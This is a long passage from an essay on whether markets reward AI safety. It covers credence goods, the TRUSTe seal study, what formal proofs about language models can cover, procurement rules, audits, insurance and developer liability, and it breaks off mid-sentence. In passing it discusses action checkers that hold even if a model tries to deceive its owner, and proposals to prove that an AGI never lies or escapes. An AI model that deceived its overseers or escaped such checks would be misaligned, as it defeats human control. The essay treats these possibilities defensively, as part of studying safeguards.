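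Protection against rare disasters is especially hard for buyers to judge. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without one, while a system with a 0.1% yearly chance has about a 99% chance. A buyer who sees no disaster in ten years therefore learns very little about which of the two he bought.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, work out what this means for competition between two AI companies. Each company can offer a more reliable model, which is slower and costs more to build and run, and can buy a truthful certificate of reliability. Only some users understand certificates, and the others see only the price and the speed.

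To illustrate, suppose that the reliable model saves each user £20 in mistakes, costs £4 more to run, and is slower by an amount that users would pay £2 to avoid. Every user would then gain £14 by switching, after paying the extra running cost. If a share *s* of users understand the certificate, the average user thinks the reliable model is worth an extra

20*s* − 2

pounds. This exceeds the £4 of extra running cost only if *s* is above 30%. The company also has to recover what it spent on building the model and getting the certificate, so the share it needs is higher still. Zhang and colleagues call the result a quality trap. Neither company builds the reliable model, although users would gain more from it than it costs.

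One remedy, a standard certificate that more people can read, raises *s*. Liability makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell, which works even if no user understands anything. A minimum standard removes the unreliable model, even from uses where a cheap and fast answer would do.

The model contains no data on how many users understand certificates, and it assumes that each company charges everyone the same price. A developer that sold its reliable AI separately to banks, which employ people to read certificates, might escape the trap, but consumers and small businesses would still be in it.

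### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Akerlof listed several institutions that help buyers judge quality, including guarantees, brand names, chain restaurants and professional licences. Independent certificates serve a similar purpose. It is usually hard to measure whether certified sellers are better than others, but *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) measures this in one case.

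TRUSTe was the best-known seal for websites that handled people's personal details, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in every registration form and counted the spam that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. The comparison covered about half a million of the most visited websites and included a rival seal, BBBOnLine, from the American Better Business Bureau. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

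| | TRUSTe members | BBBOnLine members | Sites without TRUSTe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 924 | 287 | 528,457 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 3 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if good sellers are more likely than bad ones to hold it. In his data, 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

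One objection is that sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and are also more likely to want a seal. Edelman repeated the comparison for only those sites. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

The seal was easy to get, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from it. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It charged them up to $7,999 a year, so it lost a fee when it turned a site away. By one count it had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study it received 3,416 complaints, and it required no member to change anything as a result. Its rules also didn't cover junk mail and spyware, which SiteAdvisor tested for. Visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe in general, although TRUSTe told them in its terms not to rely on it.

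TRUSTe's early members had been more trustworthy. In January 1998 it had 28 members, none of them untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. That share is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison, probably because the 1,554 include members too obscure for that comparison. The first members gave the seal a good reputation that later members could exploit, at least until visitors noticed the change.

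TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site can rewrite its privacy policy and carry on much as before. One certified site's policy allowed it to share visitors' addresses, and a single registration there brought 485 emails a week. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement over TRUSTe's failure to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

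BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But it had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones. Edelman's evidence that its members were better than average is weak, because it rests on three bad sites and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant.

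### A certificate that buyers can check

The best reply to the lemons argument is that a proof doesn't depend on the honesty or diligence of whoever issued it. TRUSTe could give its seal to a bad site, but a seller can't produce a valid proof of a property its program lacks. Buyers who doubt the seller can run the proof checker themselves instead of relying on a laboratory that earns a fee for approving the product.

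In the earlier example, a seller that could show its system was verified would earn £25 a sale before paying for the demonstration, while an unverified seller earns £20. Sellers will therefore choose to verify if convincing the buyer costs less than £5 a sale. Running a checker usually costs very little, unlike an Orange Book evaluation, so on these numbers the verified product would outcompete the unverified one without a mandate.

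In his lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) calls the general result the full disclosure principle and describes it as roughly the inverse of the lemons argument. He imagines paintings that are worth between nothing and $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. If nobody can show what a painting is worth, none will sell at any price. At $60,000, for example, only owners who value their paintings at $60,000 or less will sell. Those paintings are worth an average of $30,000 to their owners and $45,000 to buyers, so nobody will pay $60,000.

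Suppose that owners of paintings can get a free appraisal that buyers trust. The owners of the best paintings get one, which lowers what buyers will pay for the rest. The owners of the best remaining paintings then have a reason to get an appraisal too, and so on until only the owner of a worthless painting has nothing to gain from one. Buyers therefore treat a missing appraisal as a bad sign. If the same happened with AI, buyers would assume that a developer that published no proof of safety had none.

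Buyers can treat a seller's silence as a bad sign only if disclosure is cheap. Autor calculates that when an appraisal costs $5,000, only paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners get one, and the cheaper ones go unsold. Buyers also need to know that good sellers could have disclosed something. Hardly any AI system now comes with a machine-checked proof of anything, so a buyer can't conclude much from one developer's silence. The first company to publish a proof would have to explain to its customers why they should want one.

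### What the checker leaves to trust

Suppose a company buys an AI agent to pay its invoices, and the seller supplies a valid proof that no payment ever exceeds £10,000. The agent could still send 100 payments of £9,999 to a fraudster. The company can check the proof in minutes, but it has to notice on its own that the specification doesn't limit the total. It also has to work out what else might go wrong, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, and that takes someone who understands both the business and the specification.

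A seller that wants to advertise its AI as "verified" has an incentive to prove whatever is easiest. If buyers can't tell an important specification from a trivial one, the lemons problem applies to specifications too. Experts can criticise a specification if it is published, and one careful critic can inform thousands of buyers. RATP, the Paris transport company, had such experts on its staff, but most buyers of AI would have to rely on outside experts.

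The buyer also needs to know that the system he uses is the one the seller's proof covers. If he runs the software himself, he can build it from the proved source code, or compare his copy's digital fingerprint with that of the proved version. But most companies use AI over the internet. They send requests to the developer's computers and can't see which program produced the answers, or whether the developer has recently updated it.

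Some processors can help by signing a statement of which software they have loaded. The buyer then has to trust the chip maker and rely on the key inside the chip staying secret. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract such keys with inexpensive equipment, and the company that runs the server has that access.

Anyone can check the proofs of seL4, the verified kernel, because its code is public. But to check a proof about a commercial product, a buyer would normally need the program as well as the proof, and few AI companies will hand over their programs. An independent laboratory could run the checker under a confidentiality agreement. Its task would be far simpler than that of TRUSTe or a Common Criteria evaluator, and a lax laboratory would be easier to catch, but the buyer would again have to trust a third party. Cryptographic methods can show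 that a proof exists without revealing the program, though they still take a lot of computation for large programs.

A proof can therefore turn part of a credence good into something a buyer can inspect before paying. That part will be largest when the buyer runs the software himself, the code is open and the specification is short.

### What governments ask for

The US government buys enough AI to influence what sellers offer. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda with new rules for buying it. One of them, M-25-21, covers what it calls high-impact uses, in which an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and make sure people can intervene. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers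 can grant waivers.

The other memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and applies to contracts put out for bids since about the start of October 2025. It tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single seller, control how sellers use government data, and monitor performance during the contract. Sellers should also give notice before adding new AI features, which partly addresses the worry that a product may change after the buyer has examined it.

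In December 2025 a further memorandum, M-26-04, implemented President Trump's order on political bias in language models. Agencies must include contract terms that commit sellers to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Sellers must supply documents, such as a model description and an acceptable-use policy, and give users a way to report bad answers. The order also says that a seller that breaks these terms should pay for removing its system. A large customer can evidently make AI companies accept conditions that they would not have offered on their own.

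The three memoranda call for tests, documents and monitoring, but not for a formal proof. The property the government insisted on most publicly is that language models seek the truth, which a seller could not prove because nobody knows how to specify it mathematically. A seller could perhaps prove other properties, such as that its software never sends an agency's files outside an approved network.

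British defence and security bodies have more reason than most buyers to want strong assurance, because they bear the consequences when their systems fail. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers and a review of published documents. Karner and her co-authors work with a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and a centre at Imperial College London supported the study.

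The interviewees wanted assurance because they feared errors that could kill people or cause miscarriages of justice. They also had to follow policies such as the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, and they wanted to check sellers' claims, which some compared to companies marking their own homework. An intelligence agency does most of its own reviews, using standard descriptions of each model and a separate technical and policy assessment. The police had the National Physical Laboratory arrange tests of live facial recognition for accuracy and bias.

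Buyers also had trouble working out what to ask for. People used "assurance" to mean anything from narrow technical tests to legal compliance. No certification scheme showed which providers were competent, so officials often relied on their own procedures or on companies they already knew. Some assumed that any system the government bought had already been through assurance. Senior officials and purchasing staff did not always know what evidence they could demand. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still" and valued it less than delivering a system.

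Karner and colleagues do not include formal proof among the reasons for demand, the methods or the obstacles they describe. They were not studying proof, and fifteen interviews can't show that nobody in British defence wants it. But buyers who don't know which tests to request are unlikely to write a mathematical specification. One official hoped that the government would set the criteria, contractors would show that they met them, and the government would then validate the result. The Pentagon tried something similar with the Orange Book, but its agencies later waived the criteria. The pace of AI would add to the pressure to waive such criteria. Another interviewee warned that buying models the way the ministry buys tanks would produce one model a decade.

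### What companies ask for

Companies demand protection from AI sellers when they can see a loss coming. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) note in *AI Governance through Markets* that some sellers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's losses, much like the guarantee that comes first in Akerlof's list of remedies. In the best-known indemnities, Microsoft, Google and others have promised since 2023 to defend business customers whom copyright owners sue over AI-generated material.

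Copyright owners are outsiders to the sale, yet the market produced some protection against harming them because they can identify themselves and sue. Customers who might be sued have a reason to ask the seller for cover. If an AI system helped a stranger commit a crime that nobody could trace back to the system, no customer would need such cover. Omohundro expects the worst harms from AI to be of this kind.

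Survey evidence suggests that companies care about safety in some sense. In 2024 the investment company Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 technology buyers at American companies. When giving reasons for switching language models, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which markets itself partly on safety. The answers may also refer mostly to the privacy of a company's own data, which buyers would want in any case. Menlo didn't ask buyers what evidence of safety would persuade them.

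A 2025 report by an MIT group became famous for claiming that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no measurable return. The figure rests on a small sample and a narrow definition of success, but one of Karner's interviewees cited it as a reason to want assurance. This buyer feared paying for something that didn't work. The MIT group also found that executives preferred sellers they already trusted. This is the brand-name effect Akerlof described, and it makes it hard for an unknown company with an excellent proof to displace a familiar one that has none.

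No well-known contract to buy an AI system requires a machine-checked proof. This is weak evidence that buyers don't ask for one, since companies rarely publish their contracts and defence ministries keep many of theirs secret. DARPA funded proofs about software as research, not as a condition for buying a finished product. The closest product on sale may be AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which prove nothing about the chatbot itself.

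### Audits and insurance

The most developed proposal for helping outsiders judge AI companies relies on auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent experts with access to confidential information examine the developers of the most capable models. The auditors would look at the whole company, including systems it uses only internally, and cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

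The proposal has four assurance levels, which differ in how much an auditor must take on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives them more access and a broader view of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level.

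Audits and proofs have different weaknesses. An auditor can ask whether a company is worrying about the right harms, which a proof checker can't do, but the buyer has to trust the auditor's judgment. Brundage and colleagues recognize the risk of having companies pay their own auditors, and call for other ways to pay them and for a supervisory body like the one that oversees American accounting firms. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its system. A proof has an advantage there, because a computer can check it again before every release, provided that the developer keeps the proof up to date. An auditor could also confirm that the developer's servers are running the version the proof covers, which an outside customer can't see.

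Insurers may be better placed than most customers to insist on such evidence, since they employ people to assess risks and lose money when they misjudge them. Tomei and colleagues cite insurance against cyberattacks, where companies with weak security pay higher premiums or can't get cover. They think insurers could discourage AI companies from exaggerating their safety. But they also say that the opacity of AI systems makes weaknesses hard to assess, and that one faulty model could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Insurers would have no reason to ask for proof of safety if their policies excluded AI, and Brundage and colleagues report that some are asking governments for permission to exclude it.

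## What a proof about a language model would cover

Buyers who don't ask AI companies for proofs may be making a mistake, or they may be right that today's proofs would protect them from very little. In the adoption rule, this depends on *r*, the fraction of the risk that a proof removes. The size of *r* depends on what the proof is about, and a proof could be about any of four things:

- the model's outputs, for instance that it never explains how to make a nerve agent
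- the software that runs the model
- the AI system's actions, which a separate program checks against written rules before carrying them out
- the effects of the system on the world

### The model's outputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can check them one at a time. Verification tools instead calculate limits that hold for whole groups of inputs.

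Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2*x* − *y* and replaces any negative result with 0. If *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must be between 1.2 and 1.8. The tool then passes that range to the next layer of neurons. The ranges tend to become too wide. If two neurons both pass on *x* unchanged and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. If each layer doubled the width of the ranges, 50 layers would make them about 10^15 times as wide. Better tools keep track of how the neurons' values are related, but they need far more computation.

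In 2017 researchers proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks that had 300 neurons each. Later tools have handled much larger networks, mostly to show that small changes to a picture can't change how the network labels it. Most language models are transformers, and in 2024 another group proved minimum accuracy rates for tiny transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. No well-known proof of this kind covers a commercial chatbot.

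The other obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, and more computing power would not provide one. A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful text and try to prove that the chatbot never produces anything the second network would reject. The proof would not rule out harmful text that the second network fails to recognise. The form of an answer is easy to guarantee, since software can block any token that would break a required format. A bank could be sure that its chatbot always replies with a valid date, but the date could still be wrong.

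### The software that runs the model

Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL recently began Keystone, a project to verify the software that serves language models. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, supports it through a 2026 call for proposals on using AI to write proofs for cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the call offered £2.5m to £3.5m to each team that builds verified defences. This range is a rough guide to the cost of a project like Keystone, but it is not the size of Keystone's own award.

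Donaldson likes this target because it has an unusually clean specification for a large program. A transformer computes the next token as a mathematical function, *f*, of the text so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The server should therefore give each user

*f*(*weights*, *that user's text*),

whatever other users are sending at the time.

Real servers take many shortcuts. They process many users' requests together, let new requests join as others finish, split working memory into small blocks, and reuse stored results when two requests begin with the same text. Donaldson and his colleagues want to prove that a fast server with all these shortcuts still computes *f*.

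Suppose a server takes a shortcut by reusing stored results, and labels each one with a short number calculated from the text. If two different texts produce the same number, the second user's answer will build on the first user's text, which may be confidential. A tester would find this error only by trying two texts that share a number. A proof would require the programmer to show that a stored result always equals a fresh one, which would be impossible here.

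Rounding complicates the specification a little, because the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 comes to 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is. A server may add numbers in a different order when it groups requests differently, so the theorem must either fix the order or allow small differences, which will occasionally change the model's next word.

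Donaldson is concerned about attacks that shut the service down, and about failures that expose one customer's data to another when both share a graphics processor. A proof that every answer is correct would not fully prevent either. An attack could stop the server from replying without causing a wrong answer. Reusing stored results makes some replies faster, so a customer could learn from reply times that somebody else had recently sent the same text. Like Meltdown, this leak involves no wrong result, so ruling it out would take a separate theorem.

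Even a complete proof that the serving software is correct would not show that the model's answers are safe, because the specification takes the weights as given. If the weights lead a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen whenever someone presents the question as fiction, that explanation is part of *f*, and a server that satisfies the theorem must deliver it.

A buyer may also want to know that the provider is running the model he paid for. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider could save money by answering with a weaker one. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic certificate that a particular computation produced a particular answer, could expose the switch without revealing the weights. The same paper describes such proofs as infeasible for large models and instead proposes adapting methods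 that hide the user's text from the provider. Srinivasan, Youell and Zhang (2026), two of whom work for the company Lagrange Labs, present their system, DeepProve, as the first to prove a full language model's computation efficiently. The two claims may concern models of different sizes. Either way, a harmful answer can have a valid proof, because the proof shows only that the provider computed the answer correctly.

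### The system's actions

Checking what a network does doesn't require understanding the network. A small program can compare its requests with written rules and carry out only those that comply, as in Omohundro's provable contracts. AWS's verified authorization engine already does a similar job for ordinary software.

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files and may delete a file only if a recent backup exists. The property to prove is that, for every request,

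*the checker deletes the file* ⇒ *the file has a recent backup*.

The proof covers the checker, which might have a few hundred lines of code. The proof holds even if the model makes mistakes, is controlled by an attacker or tries to deceive its owner. Engineers can build such checkers now, and with AI the proofs take much less work to write.

The weakness is in the rules, which would still let this agent email the files to a competitor. In a 2024 online exchange with Omohundro, one critic gave the harder example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To prevent this, the checker would need a description of every flaw in every system the program might contact. The critic thought it realistic to prove that a program resists attack, but far beyond current methods to prove that it never damages anything else, which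 is the guarantee outsiders need.

### Effects on the world

A proof about physical events needs a world model. In a simple one, a drone flying towards a wall at speed *v* can slow down at a rate *a*, so it stops within

*v*² / (2*a*).

At 10 metres a second, with *a* equal to 5, the drone needs 10 metres to stop. A program that brakes 11 metres from the wall is therefore provably safe in this model. If a tailwind reduces *a* to 4, the drone needs 12.5 metres and hits the wall, although the proof contains no mistake. A cautious engineer could assume that *a* is at least 3 and brake 17 metres away. The drone would then be safe in any wind that kept *a* at 3 or more, but it would waste time on calm days.

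In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved properties of part of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. They assumed that each aircraft responds correctly to the advice. ACAS X and the software on Line 14 of the Paris metro both have to prevent collisions, which depend mainly on positions and speeds.

The threats that worry advocates of verified AI are much harder to model. In an August 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against them any time soon. His first example was NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but the tool didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the total failure risk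 to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. In the adoption rule, *r* would be 0.2.

Dickson then thinks through a proof that a new virus is harmless to people, which he believes would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes. False information poses a similar problem, because its effects depend on who reads it and what they do next.

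He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time. Experts have spent millions of hours on such models, and an AI as capable as a human expert would only add more hours of the same quality. Even if someone did produce a proof about a physical machine, its owner would need repeated, detailed inspections to know that the actual machine matched the one in the proof, with no hidden circuit and no later tampering.

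Dickson also argued that a proof that a drone can't crash would be extremely valuable even without any new danger from AI, so companies would already be selling such proofs if they were practical. People who want a mandate agree that no such products exist, but they blame the market. Carmakers have strong reasons to prevent crashes and have invested heavily in self-driving cars, yet none sells a car with a proof that it will not crash, so for self-driving cars impracticality is a better explanation than market failure.

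### Were the targets always narrower?

Omohundro replied that Dickson had misunderstood the proposal. He and Tegmark wanted engineers to design systems whose safety is easy to prove, rather than take an arbitrary system and prove it safe. He pointed out that engineers already have precise models of bridges, and that some bridges have lasted for centuries.

Another participant answered that bridge-building rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He thinks designs should be proven safe against every attack available to a specified class of attackers. But someone has to define that class, and an attack outside it can still succeed.

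His reply is more convincing about DNA synthesizers, which make DNA to order. Anyone can buy one for a few thousand dollars with no control over what it produces. Omohundro does not propose that the machine should work out which sequences are dangerous. It would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authorised body. The rule is simply

*the machine makes the sequence* ⇒ *the sequence has a valid signature*,

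and proving it takes no biology. Sensors would erase the machine's secret keys if anyone opened it. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper lists other goals of this sort, such as AI chips that work only in certain places or stop after a set time. One defender of the idea therefore accused Dickson of attacking an exaggerated version of it.

Both sides can quote the same paper, which also proposes proofs that an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Dickson's objections are strong against those goals and much weaker against the lock on a synthesizer. Like the rule about backups, the lock is a check on actions, and the people who sign the sequences must make the hard judgment about which ones to allow. The lock also wouldn't stop someone who owned an older synthesizer without it. Dickson's point about tampering still applies, because the proof would assume that the sensors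 notice every attempt to open the machine.

Some advocates also object that Dickson demands certainty, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proof that the chance of harm is below some limit. Dickson answered that a DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time offers little protection against someone who wants one. An attacker who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding, if the attempts were independent. A limit of one in a billion would be useful, but proving it would require almost as good a model of the world as proving that harm is impossible.

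### Ignoring good advice for good reasons

Buyers who ignore proofs could be behaving like the computer users whom Herley defended in 2009. His case against checking web addresses for phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to steal passwords, works in time as well as in money. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up. The average loss per user was therefore

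0.0037 × 600 minutes = 2.22 minutes a year.

A minute of checking a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

Some security advice was also useless against the more likely attack. A strong password doesn't help someone whose computer is infected with software that records every keystroke, so users who skipped such advice were not being careless. Similarly, a buyer worried about harmful answers gains nothing from a proof that the server computes the model's answers accurately, however cheap the proof is.

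Herley's other arguments fit AI less well. He could compare everyone's costs and losses because phishing is common and each case does limited damage. He also criticised security experts for quoting the worst case when users care about the average. The average recorded loss is a good guide for frequent attacks, but a poor one for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because it is still zero.

Cost is the biggest difference. Herley's users all had to spend time every day, and he valued a minute a day from each of 180 million American adults at $15.9bn a year. Developers write a proof once and then keep it up to date. Split among 180 million people, a £3m proof would cost each less than two pence. So Herley's argument that precautions cost more than they save doesn't apply to proof, and a buyer who rejects a proof needs a better reason, such as a low *r*.

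### A buyer who bears every loss

To tell a market failure from a rational rejection, we can ask whether a buyer would pay for the proof if he understood exactly what it covers and would personally suffer every loss that the system causes to anyone. Such a buyer has none of the problems that the market-failure arguments describe, so if he would pay and real buyers don't, the market is failing. If he would decline, the proof isn't worth its cost.

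His decision is society's version of the adoption rule, *C* < *p·L·r*. The running example has an expected loss of £100m a year. Suppose £5m of it comes from faults in the serving software, £20m from agents that break rules someone could have written down, £15m from people who use AI to design a pathogen and make it on a synthesizer, and £60m from harmful answers and from permitted actions with harmful effects. All these figures are invented, as are the costs and fractions in the table.

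| What the proof is about | Loss it addresses | Part removed | *r* | Value | Cost | Would he buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model never gives a harmful answer | £60m | None today | 0 | £0 | Any | No |
| Serving software computes *f* and keeps customers apart | £5m | 80% | 4% | £4m | £3m | Yes, just |
| Checker enforces rules on agents | £20m | 75% | 15% | £15m | £2m | Yes |
| DNA synthesizers make only signed sequences | £15m | 40% | 6% | £6m | £1m | Yes |
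| AI causes no serious harm in the world | £100m | None today | 0 | £0 | Any | No |

The buyer would pay £6m for the three available proofs, which together would remove £25m of expected loss and leave £75m. The other two aren't available to buy, so the fact that real buyers don't ask for them isn't evidence of a market failure.

He should also compare each proof with ordinary precautions. If a well-tested checker without a proof would remove £14m of the agents' losses for £500,000, the proof would add only £1m of protection for another £1.5m, so he would buy the checker alone. An attacker who searches for the checker's mistakes would change that calculation.

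A real company's decision depends on its share of each loss. With the figures in the table, a company would buy the proved checker if it bore more than about 13% of the losses the checker prevents, which is plausible when the company's agent deletes its customers' files. For serving faults, it would need to bear 75% of the losses, unless customers were willing to pay extra for better protection. The lock on DNA synthesizers is the clearest market failure of the three. It passes the test easily, but neither the company that makes a synthesizer nor the laboratory that buys it would bear more than a tiny part of the cost of an epidemic.

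If *r* is zero, no estimate of *p* and *L*, however large, makes a proof worth buying.

### Is *r* low because nobody paid to raise it?

A supporter of verified AI could reply that the test is unfair because it considers only existing proofs. Better world models and better ways to specify harm would be public goods, like the extra proofs seL4 lacks. Today's low *r* would then result from an earlier market failure in research.

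Suppose a £50m research programme might lead to a proof that prevented a quarter of the £60m annual loss from harmful answers and permitted actions, saving £15m a year. If the benefit lasted ten years, it would save £150m, so a buyer who bore all the losses would fund the research if its chance of success were above one in three (ignoring the cost of the proof itself). A company that bore 10% of the losses would save only £15m over the ten years, so it would not fund the research alone even if success were certain.

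Dickson's examples suggest that money is only part of the problem. Biologists have had strong medical reasons to model cells and map brains, but enormous effort has produced nothing close to the models he describes. Research on specifications for AI is newer and smaller, so a lack of funding is a more plausible explanation there. ARIA's programme originally had wider ambitions, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes a shift towards tools for writing proofs and their use in cybersecurity, where the targets are narrower. ARIA attributes the shift to the rapid advance of AI, so the shift is not evidence that work on world models had failed.

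If underfunded research is the cause, the direct remedy is to fund more research. A legal requirement might encourage companies to do some of it, since they could not sell without a proof. But while nobody can specify what counts as a harmful answer, companies would have to comply by proving something else.

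## Frontier developers, 2023–2026: catastrophic risk that falls on outsiders

Research on specifying harm would matter most to the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Advocates of a mandate worry most about disasters that these companies' models might cause or help someone cause, such as an engineered pandemic. Hardly any of the victims would be the developer's customers, which makes this the clearest case of an externality.

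### What a developer could pay

Omohundro doubts that victims could prove whose model did the damage. Even if they could, the developer might be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether a sudden $20bn liability would bankrupt the main developers. He chose that figure because it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company. The table gives the finances he found in mid-2025.

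| Company | Value | Yearly revenue | Could it pay $20bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Trillions each | Hundreds of billions each | Yes |
| OpenAI | $300bn | $13bn (forecast) | Uncertain |
| xAI | $80bn | $100m | Probably, given Elon Musk's wealth |
| Anthropic | $60bn | $2bn | Perhaps, by raising more money |
| Mistral | $6bn | $30m | Probably not |

These figures were soon out of date. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that Anthropic went public on 19 November. A $20bn liability probably wouldn't bankrupt either company now.

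A catastrophe could cost far more than $20bn, though. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. If an engineered pandemic did the same damage, a developer worth $1.4 trillion could pay only about 10% of the cost, even if it sold everything it had at full price. In practice it could pay less, because the news would destroy much of its value first. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with nuclear power, where American law has capped the industry's liability for accidents since 1957. They point out that the cap does nothing to limit the harm.

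Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, and thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more. He does not think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund his article.

### What a delay costs

In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue. That price makes sense only if the company wins a large share of a much bigger market. If a developer worth £1 trillion lost 1% of its value by releasing a model a month late while its rivals carried on, the delay would cost it £10bn. That is 500 times the £20m a year that verification cost in the earlier example.

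If every rival also waited a month, the developer might lose almost nothing, so *C* in the adoption rule depends partly on what competitors do. A law or agreement that bound all of them could make the same precaution much cheaper for each.

Trout cites signs that developers have neglected the rarest and worst risks. Journalists reported that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, or finished them after releasing the model. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control AI more capable than people. In one survey, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted the field to give safety research more priority, though researchers' opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison of costs and benefits would be.

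### Where customers reward safety

Markets reward some kinds of safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the usual incentives: customers avoid products that harm them, courts award damages, and regulators punish bad practice. Trout gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. These errors put off business customers, so a developer that eliminated them would gain sales.

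Askell and her co-authors expect these incentives to weaken when buyers can't judge a risk or when the risk falls on other people. Competition can then push each company to develop faster than it would like. The table illustrates the problem with invented profits for a developer with one rival.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | £10bn | £4bn |
| Developer races | £14bn | £6bn |

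Racing pays more whatever the rival does, so both companies race and earn £6bn each, although each would earn £10bn if both were careful. If customers or courts punish recklessness enough to cut the £14bn to £9bn, being careful becomes the better choice against a careful rival, but racing is still better against a racing one. Each company's decision then depends on whether it trusts the other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that help companies cooperate, including trust, a small gain from cheating and a small loss from being cheated.

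### A model provider and its competing clients

Tsoy models how much safety a market supplies when competing companies buy access to a language model and bear the losses from its accidents. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. Both the provider and the companies can reduce accidents by training the model on more examples of safe behaviour.

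Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how many general safety examples to use, *n*.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how many examples of its own to add, *k*.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

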